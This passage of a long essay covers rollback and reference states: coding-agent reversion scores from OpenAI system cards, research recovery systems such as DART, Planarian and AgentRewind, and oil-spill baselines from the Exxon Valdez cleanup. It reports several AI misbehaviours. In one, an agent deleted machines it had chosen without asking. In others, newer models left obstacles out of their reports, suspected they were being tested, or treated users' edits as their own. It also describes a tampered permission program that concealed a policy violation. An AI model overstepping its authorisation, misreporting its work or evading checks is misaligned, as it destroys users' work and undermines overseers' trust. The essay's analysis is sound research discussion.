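| Reverses only its own line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that did nothing would presumably score 1 for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08, so it probably tried to revert its own changes and removed the user's edits too. Its training had rewarded it for keeping edits that conflicted with its work, but that habit apparently didn't carry over to tasks that call for deletion. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test sessions, so chance may explain part of the drop from GPT-5.2-Codex's scores.

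The improvement from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 is also narrower than the jump in perfect reversion suggests, because the newer model got much better at fully removing its own changes but only slightly better at protecting the user's work. This assumes that each score is a share of test sessions and that a reversion counts as perfect only if the user's work survives. Under those assumptions, GPT-5.4 Thinking reverted perfectly in 18% of sessions, kept the user's work but mishandled its own in another 35%, and lost at least some of the user's work in the remaining 47%. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 52%, 5% and 43%.

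Long sessions make a perfect result hard to reach, because one wrong decision spoils it. Suppose a folder contains 40 separate changes and the agent correctly identifies the author of each one 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will sort all 40 correctly in

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

of sessions. To reach 90%, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each change. The 40 changes are an invented number, but the calculation shows why an agent that rarely confuses its work with the user's can still fail about half of these tests.

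### When the agent mistakes the user's work for its own

A separate study of GPT-5.5 found a similar confusion. OpenAI cut off internal coding sessions partway through and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each continue from the same point. Another model simulated the responses of tools and outside systems so neither tested model could do real damage. An automated monitor then looked for bad behaviour.

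GPT-5.5 showed a statistically significant increase in several types of behaviour, including acting as though existing work was its own. OpenAI doesn't give a separate rate for this type. Nearly all the extra problems were low severity, and the rate of serious ones was 0.01% for both models.

When an agent has to undo something, this mistake could matter more than the severity ratings suggest. "Revert your own changes and leave the user's alone" is a good rule, but an agent that believes it wrote the programmer's two lines will follow the rule and delete them. More caution about other people's work wouldn't protect the lines, because the agent thinks it wrote them.

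Better records would help. A copy of the folder from the start of the session shows which changes came before the agent's. If the product also logs each of the agent's edits, it can usually find the user's later changes by elimination. Shell commands make this harder. If the agent runs a program to tidy a file's layout, the program may rewrite all five lines, including the two that the programmer changed. Every line then looks like the agent's work, although the programmer chose the values of $6 and 30 days.

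When the agent can't work out who made a change, it should ask. The person who made the edit can answer easily, and answering takes far less effort than retyping lost work.

### Newer models and different tests

OpenAI changed the test for its next models, three versions of GPT-5.6 named Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. The new test, described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), measures whether an agent can complete a task without overwriting changes and data that the testers have placed in its way. One score counts only whether the agent avoided overwriting anything, and the other also requires it to complete the task correctly.

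| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined score gives a model no credit for avoiding overwrites by doing nothing. It also shows how much an avoidance score alone can overstate a model's performance. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases, but it also completed the task in only half of those.

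Sol overwrote protected work somewhat more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting things, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them so that the agent could be more independent. The small increase in overwriting may be a result of that change. The card's section on destructive actions no longer includes the two reversion scores.

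OpenAI also describes a possible loss of this kind during its own use of Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their processes and forcibly removed *worktrees*, which are extra working folders attached to a git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone.

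Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the removal is forced. Like the Antigravity agent's "safe" label, forcing the removal bypassed the step at which someone might have noticed the user's work. OpenAI's account is a summary by its automated monitor, and it doesn't show whether anything was lost.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results on related tests. In simulated office work with e-mail, web browsers, project management and sales software, Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding OpenAI's standard instructions on when to ask for confirmation reduced Sol's rate to 0.0% as well, and Astra's stayed at 0.0%.

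OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 of its own coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This suspicion could make Astra's behaviour look better than it would be in ordinary use, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs.

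This is good evidence that Astra does less serious damage than Sol in coding work. But the flags cover everything from deleting cloud data to misusing passwords, and OpenAI doesn't count reverted edits separately. The office tests don't involve git, and the card's model-safety and alignment sections contain no reversion scores. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions but 0.01 for perfect reversion, so a low rate of destructive actions is a poor guide to whether Astra can remove its own work from a shared folder. GPT-5.5's 0.52 for perfect reversion and 0.57 for preserving the user's work appear to be the newest published scores for that task.

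OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a shared folder, that omission could hide a failed repair. An agent that can't separate its changes from the programmer's might restore the last commit instead, erasing the programmer's uncommitted edits. If it then reports only that it "reverted the change", the programmer has no reason to look for the missing edits.

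## Software that chooses the restore point for an agent

An agent that undoes its own mistake often restores whatever is easiest to reach, such as the last commit. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 choose the restore point more systematically, using rules, records of later work or a separate review. Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, ranks rollback as the rarest capability.

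### The newest snapshot and the newest supported one

In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhihui Zhang and Wei Liu separate the newest snapshot in storage from the newest one that the evidence still supports. If B is the set of stored snapshots, then

newest saved = max B

newest supported = max {b ∈ B : Supported(b | X, f, E, Π)}

"max" picks the most recent snapshot. X is the system's current condition, f is the failure, E is the evidence (such as test results and approvals), and Π is the policy that says what evidence is enough. Because the definition includes the failure and the current evidence, a snapshot that has enough evidence now can later fall short.

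In their example, an agent editing a document saves version A, which is approved. It then tries an edit and saves version B, which fails a required check. Next, a tool call fails and the agent has to recover. Starting over would repeat the approved work, and restoring B, the newest snapshot, would bring back the rejected edit. The newest supported snapshot is A. If A's approval had expired by then, no snapshot would be supported, and the software should stop or ask a person.

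A supported snapshot isn't always enough for the agent to continue. Suppose the failed call was a payment, and the connection dropped before the agent learned whether it had gone through. Version A of the document is still sound, but repeating the call could pay the bill twice. Zhang and Liu therefore require the software to approve a snapshot and a next action together.

### Good results from a forbidden starting point

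Zhang and Liu tested the distinction on documents that had to keep a particular phrase, heading, citation or number. A language model rewrote an approved version and left out the required item, so the new version failed its check. A formatting tool then wrote to the file and appeared to time out. Zhang and Liu gave each of 20 rejected versions to two programs. One restored the newest saved version, and the other restored the newest version with a recorded approval. In both cases, a language model then repaired the document.

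| Result | Restores newest saved version | Restores newest approved version |
|---|---|---|
| Started from a permitted version | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Restored its chosen version exactly | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Final document passed the check | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Someone who looked only at the final documents would think both programs had recovered correctly. Starting from an approved version didn't produce better documents in this test, and the first row doesn't show that it does, because that row follows directly from the programs' rules.

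The starting point could still matter when the final check is narrow. Suppose the rejected edit removed a citation and also changed a price. The repair puts the citation back, the check covers only the citation, and the wrong price stays. An approved version from before the edit would have had the right price. The experiment didn't measure such errors.

A separate test measured how much work a snapshot saves. When a task failed at its eighth step, starting over took 16 actions in total, while restoring a snapshot took 9. Both restoration rules saved the same amount of work because the newest snapshot in this test was also the newest approved one.

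Zhang and Liu also tested whether software would refuse to continue when it should. They wrote six groups of three cases. In each group, one case required the software to continue, one had only expired evidence, and one had a sound snapshot but an unresolved outside effect that ruled out every next action. The software decided correctly in all 36 runs. A program that always refused would have been right in every case except those that required it to continue.

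The design keeps a count of recovery attempts outside the snapshots. If the snapshots included the count, each rollback would reset it, and an agent could keep returning to the same point forever.

### Checking whether later work depends on the failed step

A snapshot can be well supported by evidence and still conflict with work the agent has finished since. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. In the first, it reads three people's calendars and lists possible meeting times. In the second, it picks a time and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to have been out of date. The software can easily roll back the first subtask and run it again, but the invitations may then refer to a time that is no longer on the list.

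DART decides whether to allow such a rollback in four steps:

1. **Find the failed subtask.** DART identifies it by its type, the item it dealt with and how many times the agent had worked on that item. In one test, an agent had filled the same slot in a schedule twice. Without the count, two subtasks matched, and restoring the older one would have erased a corrected value.
2. **Certify the points where work can restart.** At each point, DART must be able to tell which subtask it belongs to, that subtask's result must be complete enough to hand over, the repeated work must stay within the subtask, and the policy must allow a return past any outside effects.
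3. **Attach snapshots to the subtask.** DART takes one when the subtask begins and others when it reaches a certified point.
4. **Choose the latest acceptable snapshot.** DART rejects a rollback if a finished later subtask used the failed subtask's results, or if it would cross an effect that the policy treats as irreversible. If no snapshot passes, DART refuses and reruns the whole task.

DART finds dependent work by comparing what the failed subtask wrote with what later subtasks read, as dependency tracing does in database repair. It is designed to overestimate these connections, so it may block some harmless rollbacks.

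In the calendar example, the second subtask used the list of times, so DART won't roll back the first subtask alone. Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as "always safe", which is too strong here. A new run doesn't withdraw the invitations, and the three people might receive a second set for a different time. Someone still has to compensate by canceling the first meeting.

DART also needs an observable error, such as a timeout or a missing input. Out-of-date calendar data can look like a normal result, so another check would have to find the problem first.

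### DART's tests and the comparison with LangGraph

The main tests covered navigation, filling in schedules, and diagnosis. In the hardest cases, the agent had already committed some work before the failure. In one, it had submitted a schedule and then failed to produce the final display. Restoring the start of the subtask would have taken the agent back to a point before the submission. DART instead restored a snapshot from after the submission and repeated one action.

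The table shows the median number of actions each successful method repeated in these cases.

| Task | DART | Restore start of subtask | Rerun whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1 | always failed | 18 |
| Schedule | 1 | always failed | 29 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | always failed | 16.5 |

Another method, which restored a broader snapshot, also succeeded in navigation and diagnosis but repeated 4 or 5 actions. In ordinary cases, where the start of the subtask was safe to return to, DART repeated as many actions as the simpler methods. DART therefore helps mainly when an agent commits some of its work before a failure.

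Yang and colleagues also examined 47 of DART's decisions, 35 to allow a rollback and 12 to refuse one. They judged none of the allowed rollbacks unsafe and none of the refusals unnecessary. The 35 rollbacks weren't a random sample of real use, and nobody outside the project audited the results. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no unsafe rollbacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

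*LangGraph*, a widely used toolkit for building agents, includes checkpoints. Yang and colleagues built their own recovery program on top of it and compared that program with DART in four settings. DART always succeeded in all four. The LangGraph program always succeeded in three but always failed in the fourth, schedules with committed work.

This shows that restoring a checkpoint can fail when later work depends on it, but it's weaker evidence about LangGraph itself. The LangGraph program was faster than DART in some settings. In the ordinary navigation cases, it took a median of 0.6 seconds to recover, compared with 3.3 seconds for DART. In another of the paper's tests, it completed a scheduling case with all five language models. Yang and colleagues also added DART's rules to a LangGraph program, which still recovered successfully in every setting they tried.

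### Recording how to undo remote changes

DART does not roll back past an irreversible effect. Planarian, which saves old database values before an agent changes them, tries to ensure in advance that every remote change can be undone.

Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report about its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changed. To keep the two consistent, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the agent's machine, and copies its files and running programs. It then records how many remote calls the agent has made. To return to that moment, it compensates for every later remote call in reverse order and restores the local copy.

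Planarian records the old values and which rows a database change touched, all in the same transaction as the change. If the agent changes one customer's address and adds two customers, Planarian can later restore the old address and delete the two new rows. If Planarian has no way to compensate for a request, it rejects the request before executing any of it.

This protection limits what an agent can do. Each service needs its own compensation rules, and Guo and colleagues built them only for databases. An agent that had to send an e-mail would need a different rule.

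Planarian can also start several attempts from one snapshot. Each attempt gets its own copy of the local machine, but most remote services can't make separate copies of their data. If a service offers only compensation, Planarian keeps the extra attempts from using it so that one attempt can't undo another's changes.

In a Mario video game, an agent that could return to earlier moments scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. The ability to return explains only part of the improvement. Agents also scored higher when Planarian took snapshots they couldn't use than when they had no snapshots, perhaps because the pauses changed the games' timing.

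The snapshots added little time to ordinary work.

| Work | Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 9 | 1% | 20% |
| Software building and configuration | 16 | under 3% | 59% |
| Remote databases | 50 | 3% | not tested |

Planarian saves time by copying only what has changed, and it takes many snapshots while the agent waits for its language model to respond. With a faster model, less of that work would fit into the wait.

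The tests replayed recorded actions in a controlled environment and didn't cover what happens if a compensation fails. Suppose the agent has made five remote changes and the service goes offline after Planarian has reversed two of them. The other three remain, and restoring the local snapshot would create a combination of local and remote state that had never existed. The sagas used for long database transactions have the same weakness. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the same data, which is often untrue of a shared calendar or a shop's database.

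### What to remember after going back

If a rollback also erased the agent's record of what it had tried, the agent would probably repeat its mistake. Planarian keeps the conversation intact and adds a note about the restored state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rolls back the conversation along with the files, but adds a summary of the failed attempt.

With AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back and chooses from a list of earlier points. In one test, an agent had to repair a program for astronomy images and then make a catalogue. Six of the images had been damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which replaced the six files with valid ones.

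An agent that carried on without going back tried to recreate the damaged files, but the new contents didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs to the program. It met 8. The agent using AgentRewind went back to just before it made the catalogue, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. It warned against the wrong setting in its summary and met all 10 requirements.

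Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using 82 engineering tasks and the language model GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Keeps the later conversation | 65.9% |
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Goes back without a summary | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Going back without a summary was worse than never going back. Restoring only the conversation was even worse, because the agent no longer knew about recent changes to the files it was working with.

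The 82 tasks suit this kind of system unusually well. Zhuang and colleagues designed them around steps that can interfere with each other, and after each failed submission the agent learned which requirement it had missed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for an agent that never returned to an earlier state. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it does not undo network requests or changes to outside services.

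A summary can mislead the agent. Suppose an agent takes a key from a drawer, opens the wrong door, and is then returned to a point before it took the key. "The key was in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is now false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore records discoveries and past attempts separately from the agent's current situation.

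They also use a different rule for choosing the snapshot. A language model reviews the work, describes what went wrong, and narrows the search to the part of the history that probably caused it. It then looks for

r* = max {i : snapshot i escapes the failure}

within that part. This is the latest moment at which the obstacle is absent, so it preserves as much progress as possible. If an agent used up its only battery at step 12 and noticed at step 20, the rule would pick the snapshot just before step 12. Restoring step 19 would be pointless because the battery would still be empty.

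On a set of simulated science experiments, an agent using the model DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of tasks with both rollback and these notes, 70.5% with the notes alone, and 69.4% with rollback alone. A language model judges whether a restore point "escapes the failure", and no test confirms its answer. If the model misunderstands what went wrong, it can send the agent back to a point where the same problem will happen again.

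### When the system was broken before the agent arrived

All these methods assume that the history contains a good state. An agent that repairs a failing cloud service may not have one, because the service is already broken when the agent starts work, and the last healthy version may be hours old.

STRATUS, described by Chen, Pan and colleagues in 2025, is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. Its main safety rule, *transactional no-regression*, is that a repair attempt must not leave the service worse than it was before. If an attempt makes the service worse, STRATUS undoes it and can then try something else. The reference state is the broken service as the agents found it.

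Suppose one in five orders on a shop's website is failing. An agent restarts the wrong program, and now half of them fail. Under this rule, the agents return the website to the state in which one in five fails. That state is still faulty, but it gives the next attempt a known starting point and stops the damage from building up.

STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents of its kind on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of simulated cloud faults. This supports using the rule as part of a repair system, though the systems compared also differed in other ways.

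The rule is a minimum standard, like comparing an outcome with a world in which nobody had deployed the agent. It depends on how people measure the condition of the service. If the only measure is the share of failing orders, an agent could improve it by deleting 40 orders that were waiting for payment. Comparing the result with the condition before the attempt can also mislead when an outage is getting worse by itself. If the share of failing orders would have risen from 20% to 35% without the agent's attempt, an agent that holds it at 25% has helped, but this comparison would count the attempt as harmful.

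### How often agents repair a mistake without a snapshot

In many ordinary services, an agent has no snapshot to restore and must repair a mistake with the same tools that caused it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents do this. They collected 129 mistakes that language models made on their own while handling phone accounts, banking, personal apps and similar tasks. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded.

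Each test restored the situation as it was immediately after such a mistake and asked a model to continue from there. Most models had to deal with another model's mistake. The researchers gave them one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. They tested 12 models in 5,760 runs.

A complete recovery required the model to correct the mistake, leave protected information intact and finish the original task. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user what had gone wrong.

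| Help | Complete recoveries, best model | Complete recoveries, all models | Mistakes corrected, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 27% | 5% | 11% |

The best model was GPT-6.1-sol, but it ran on only 75 of the 129 mistakes, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the ten models that also worked on the personal apps. Both commercially hosted models came from OpenAI, so the tests don't show how well Anthropic's or Google's hosted models would do.

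Most models gained almost nothing from learning which action was wrong. The repair plan helped more because it described what the action had changed and, where the researchers had found one, a working way to undo it. This gave the model a reference state and often a way to reach it, but the test can't show how much each one helped.

Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues found a working correction for 57 of these mistakes and proved that 15 could not be corrected with the available tools. They couldn't determine whether the remaining 57 were correctable. For phone, banking and similar mistakes with a known correction, even the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. In one group, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 18 such mistakes but never finished the user's task.

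The opposite also happened in the tests with personal apps, where 84 runs completed the task but 40 of them left the original mistakes in place, some of them duplicate payments. A test that checked only whether the agent had finished would have counted all 84 as successes, much as a check of the final document failed to reveal a forbidden starting point.

With a repair plan, 84 runs in one group corrected the mistake at some point, but 13 of them later undid the correction. OpenAI's reversion scores for coding agents measure a related skill, but they come from different tasks and aren't comparable with these rates.

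Dokme and colleagues also looked at when a mistake becomes impossible to correct. In 30 of the original attempts, they could identify the exact moment for nine mistakes, and it was always the mistaken action itself. Another 14 mistakes were still correctable when the attempt ended. For the nine, an agent would have needed a snapshot from before the action, because one taken after something looked wrong would have been too late.

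### Who decides what counts as a good state

People supply many of the rules behind these choices. Zhang and Liu wrote the approvals and checks for their tests, and Planarian needs someone to program each compensation. For DART, a reviewer has to decide which points in a subtask are safe to return to and which effects are irreversible. In the one timed session that Yang and colleagues report, reviewing the scheduling task took 27 minutes and four manual decisions. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors, so a newcomer might need longer. Every new kind of task also needs its own review.

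Software can correctly follow a bad rule. Suppose a shop considers a stock record good if its entries add up and the total isn't negative. The false record of 77 passes both checks, so the software would count it as supported. A better rule would require a photograph or a count of the shelves before any large write-off. No system described here would identify the need for that rule by itself.

An old snapshot may also contain a permission that a user has since withdrawn, and restoring the snapshot could give an agent access it should no longer have. *Always-On Agents* warns that stored credentials can keep working long after the user meant them to expire. A well-designed system would recheck permissions after each rollback.

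The rules also need protection from the agent. In one test, Zhang and Liu replaced the program that requests permission with a version that allowed itself more actions. An action outside the original policy went ahead, and the log looked consistent because the altered program had also supplied the policy used to check it. Checking against a copy of the policy saved before that program started revealed the violation, but only after the action had happened, and the check did not reverse it.

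## An oil spill: a legal baseline that no one recorded, and cleaning that did harm

A coast has no snapshot to restore, of the kind a database may have. When an oil spill kills birds, clams and seaweed there, the people planning the repair have to work out the reference state, often without any good counts from before the spill.

### The condition without the spill

In the United States, the Oil Pollution Act gives this job to *trustees*, officials who act for the public and assess the damage. Their rules are in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, where *§ 990.30 Definitions* defines the baseline as the condition of natural resources and their services that "would have existed had the incident not occurred". A service is something a resource does for people or wildlife, such as when a beach gives birds a place to feed.

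The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, uses nearly the same words. It adds that the estimate should rest on "the best information available".

Both laws therefore use a harm-removed state as the reference state, meaning the conditions that would exist if the spill had not happened but the weather, fishing and other influences had been the same. Estimating those conditions requires the theoretical reconstruction that the International Law Commission wanted to avoid.

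The state that would have existed without the spill differs from the state before it if a population was already changing. Suppose a colony had 1,000 birds before a spill and would have declined to 900 five years later without it. If observers then count 700, the loss from the spill is 200 birds. Comparing 700 with the original 1,000 would overstate that loss by including 100 birds that would have disappeared anyway. If the colony would instead have grown to 1,100, the same comparison would understate the loss by 100.

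The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation for people who assess such damage, describes the baseline as the condition the resource would be in today without the release. It adds that this can differ from the earlier condition because of permitted events. If a lawfully built harbour drove away 50 of the missing birds, the baseline would be 850 and the shortfall 150.

The European definition also contains the phrase "at the time of the damage", which leaves some doubt about how to treat changes after the spill. Member states have applied the term "baseline condition" differently, according to a record on Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking.

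The American rules require both *primary restoration*, which returns the resource to its baseline, and *compensatory restoration*, which makes up for what people and wildlife lost in the meantime. If the shortfall of 200 birds shrank evenly to zero over the next four years, the colony would lose another 400 bird-years, and the trustees might make up for them by protecting a nesting site elsewhere. Primary restoration includes natural recovery, so leaving a beach alone can count as restoring it.

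### Where the figure of 900 comes from

The American rules let trustees estimate a baseline from historical data, reference data, control data or counts of changes such as dead animals, alone or in combination. Each source can be disputed. An industry presentation, the Coastal Response Research Center's *lessons learned regulatory requirements to consider baseline in nrda industry experience* (2022), lists recurring disputes over which reference area to use and how to handle natural variation and older damage.

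**Earlier records** show what was there, but a single count may come from an unusual year. On an unoiled beach in Alaska's Crab Bay, mussels covered 3% of the rock at one level in April 1989. Predatory snails had eaten nearly all of them by the following summer, and by 1993 mussels covered 7.5%. Anyone who treated the April count as normal would have seen a collapse in 1990 and a boom in 1993, although oil caused neither change.

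**Reference sites** show how conditions changed elsewhere. If a colony outside the spill area fell from 500 birds to 450, the same 10% decline would take the damaged colony from 1,000 to 900. This works only if the two colonies would have changed alike without the spill. In *On Drawing Conclusions Nine Years After the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, Wiens, Day and colleagues (2001) raised this objection to a study of seabirds in Alaska, arguing that inherent differences between the oiled and unoiled areas affected its design.

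Models project the population forward, and small changes in their assumptions can greatly change the result. The table starts with 1,000 birds and compares the projected population after five years with the observed 700.

| Assumed yearly decline without the spill | Expected birds | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 951 | 251 |
| 2.1% | 900 | 200 |
| 4% | 815 | 115 |

If nobody knows the rate more precisely than this, an honest estimate is a range from 115 to 251. The industry's list of disputes also includes whether to use a range or a single figure.

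Counting dead animals avoids the need for a forecast, but it requires guessing what share of them searchers found. Finding 40 dead birds means the spill killed 200 if searchers found one in five, or 100 if they found two in five. Even an exact death toll wouldn't equal the shortfall five years later, since some of those birds would have died by then anyway and others would have raised chicks.

### Three kinds of beach in Prince William Sound

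The tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. It spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, and the cleanup was the largest up to that time, according to the National Academies' *Gulf-Alaska Knowledge Exchange* (2025). The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Intertidal Organisms* reports that more than 1,400 miles of coast were oiled, about 220 of them heavily.

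The Oil Pollution Act dates from 1990, so the trustees worked under an older law on hazardous substances. The older law's rules, also in the eCFR, now define the baseline in almost the same way.

Crews washed many of the beaches with high-pressure hot water, which their equipment could heat to about 60°C. They left some oiled stretches alone so that researchers could separate the effects of the cleaning from those of the oil. *Trends in Natural Removal of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1991) describes 18 oiled stations where NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, tracked the oil, including four on shores set aside in this way.

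NOAA's biological programme divided its sites into three groups. *Evaluation of the Condition of Prince William Sound Shorelines* (Houghton, Gilmour and colleagues, 1996) defines them as follows.

| Group | Oil in 1989 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unoiled | No significant oil | None reported |
| Oiled, not hot-washed | Light to heavy | None, or milder methods such as cool water |
| Oiled and hot-washed | Mostly moderate to heavy | High-pressure hot water, usually with other methods |

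On rocky shores, ecologists laid square frames, each covering a quarter of a square metre, along lines parallel to the water at up to three heights. They estimated how much of the rock was covered by seaweeds, including rockweed, a brown seaweed that shelters many other species. They also recorded limpets, periwinkles, mussels, barnacles and predatory snails. On sand and gravel beaches, they dug for clams and took sediment cores to count the small animals living there. In 1994 they sampled 18 rocky sites and 12 with softer ground.

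### What the hot water killed

The clearest evidence that washing did harm comes from two tests that Exxon sponsored in 1989, in which biologists examined beaches before and after they were washed. Most of the main plants and animals had survived three to four months on heavily oiled shores, generally in numbers similar to those on unoiled shores. Less than three hours of washing then killed 60% to 100% of every dominant group except barnacles.

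The damage varied with height on the shore. At one islet, rockweed covered 79.6% of the middle level before washing removed all of it. By 1994 it had recovered to only 30%. Lower down, the rockweed survived, but long-lived red seaweeds fell from more than 70% cover to less than 20% and stayed there for the next five years.

On gravel beaches, the force of the water did more harm than its heat. It pushed sand and fine gravel downhill, burying clams under 20 to 30 centimetres of sediment. It also carried away the finest particles and the organic matter that many animals that live in the sediment eat. At one beach in Northwest Bay, researchers had counted clams after the oil arrived but before the washing.

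| Time of count | Littleneck clams per quarter of a square metre |
|---|---|
| April 1989, oiled but not yet washed | 13.25 |
| June 1989, after washing | 7.59 |
| July 1990 | 0.80 |
| 1991 | 0 |
| 1994 | 10.0 |

The oil alone is unlikely to explain a fall to zero, because from 1990 on, clam densities on oiled beaches that weren't hot-washed didn't differ significantly from those on unoiled beaches. Delayed effects of the oil may still have caused some of the decline.

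Clams were also slow to return. In the best year for washed beaches, researchers found 13 young clams in the same area, compared with 28 to 143 on unoiled beaches, depending on the year. Houghton and colleagues suspected that young clams needed the fine sediment that the washing had removed, and they began an experiment in 1994 to test this.

Hot water did remove stranded oil, as intended, so NOAA's *Lessons Learned From the Exxon Valdez Spill* doesn't rule out using it again. But it recommends discussing set-aside sites when planning for future spills. Oil left behind can last a long time. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Lingering Oiled Beaches, Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (2026) estimates that the immediate cleanup recovered only about 10% of the oil. The state still reports on beaches where some remains.

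### Who decided which beaches to wash

Researchers didn't assign beaches to the three groups at random. The washed beaches tended to have more oil to begin with. At the upper level of the rocky shore, all eight washed stations had been heavily oiled, while one of the three unwashed stations had been only lightly oiled. At the lower level, both unwashed stations had light oil and all four washed stations had moderate or heavy oil. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to the oil rather than the washing.

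The washed gravel beaches were also somewhat more exposed to waves, which can keep sediment moving and make it harder for small animals to settle. Houghton and colleagues worried that these beaches might never have supported the same communities as the others. Counts from before the washing suggest that wave exposure isn't the whole explanation. In 1994, the oiled beach at Northwest Bay still had a much poorer community than it had in April 1989.

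The treatment records were also a weakness because they covered stretches of coast up to several kilometres long, while a study site was typically about 50 metres wide. The researchers also checked with people who had been there in 1989, and left one site out of the comparison because they were still unsure what crews had done to it.

DeVogelaere and Foster (1994), in *Damage and Recovery in Intertidal Fucus gardneri Assemblages*, studied rockweed near its upper limit. Eighteen months after the spill, it covered 80% of the rock on unoiled sites and less than 1% on all the sites that had been oiled and cleaned. They compared intense cleaning with milder cleaning and had no sites that were oiled but not cleaned, so these figures combine the harm from the oil with the harm from the cleaning.

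Other teams disagreed about how to choose sites. In 1990 the trustees ran one large shoreline study and Exxon ran another. According to *Comparison of two shoreline assessment programs*, the trustees matched oiled sites with similar unoiled ones and concentrated on moderate to heavy oil, which made an effect easier to detect. Exxon's team sampled randomly within different categories of shore. Studying mainly heavily oiled beaches can't show the average damage along the whole coast, while averaging over many lightly oiled beaches can hide severe damage on a few. In *Sampling design begets conclusions*, Peterson, McDonald and colleagues (2001) reviewed how such design decisions affected the rival studies' findings.

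Experiments can avoid the problem because researchers choose which ground to disturb. *Long-term physical and biological recovery of disturbed intertidal beach habitat* (Shigenaka, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Prince William Sound that simulated the cleanup.

### Why some researchers looked for parallel change

The hot water killed the grazing animals along with the old rockweed, so new rockweed grew almost unchecked. By 1992 many washed beaches looked healthy because they had more rockweed cover than the unoiled beaches. But the new plants were all about the same age, and in 1994 many of them weakened and died back together. A natural shore has patches of different ages, so one generation can die without changing the total cover much.

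A beach can therefore match the unoiled average for a year without having recovered. Houghton and colleagues counted a population as recovered only when it fluctuated within the same limits as on unoiled beaches. By that standard, the washed beaches had still not recovered in 1994. Puget Sound Institute's *36 Years of repeated photo monitoring after the Exxon Valdez oil spill* (2026) uses a similar definition, which requires researchers to measure the natural variation first, for example by repeatedly photographing the same places.

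NOAA's researchers later used a different test, called *parallelism*. NOAA's *Has Prince William Sound Recovered From the Spill?* explains that a return to earlier conditions isn't a realistic goal on a shore that is always changing, so the researchers asked whether populations on oiled and unoiled beaches rose and fell together. This resembles the use of the second bird colony, which supplied a rate of change rather than a target number.

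Skalski, Fukuyama and colleagues give the main reason for this choice in *Sampling Effort in Assessments of Oil-Spill Impacts to Intertidal Organisms*. Oil may reach one beach and miss the next because their currents differ, and currents also affect what lives on each beach. Without reliable counts from before the spill, researchers can't assume that the beaches once had equal populations.

An invented example shows how the test works.

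| Year | Clams on unoiled beach | Clams on washed beach | Washed as share of unoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1991 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 1992 | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| 1993 | 110 | 55 | 50% |
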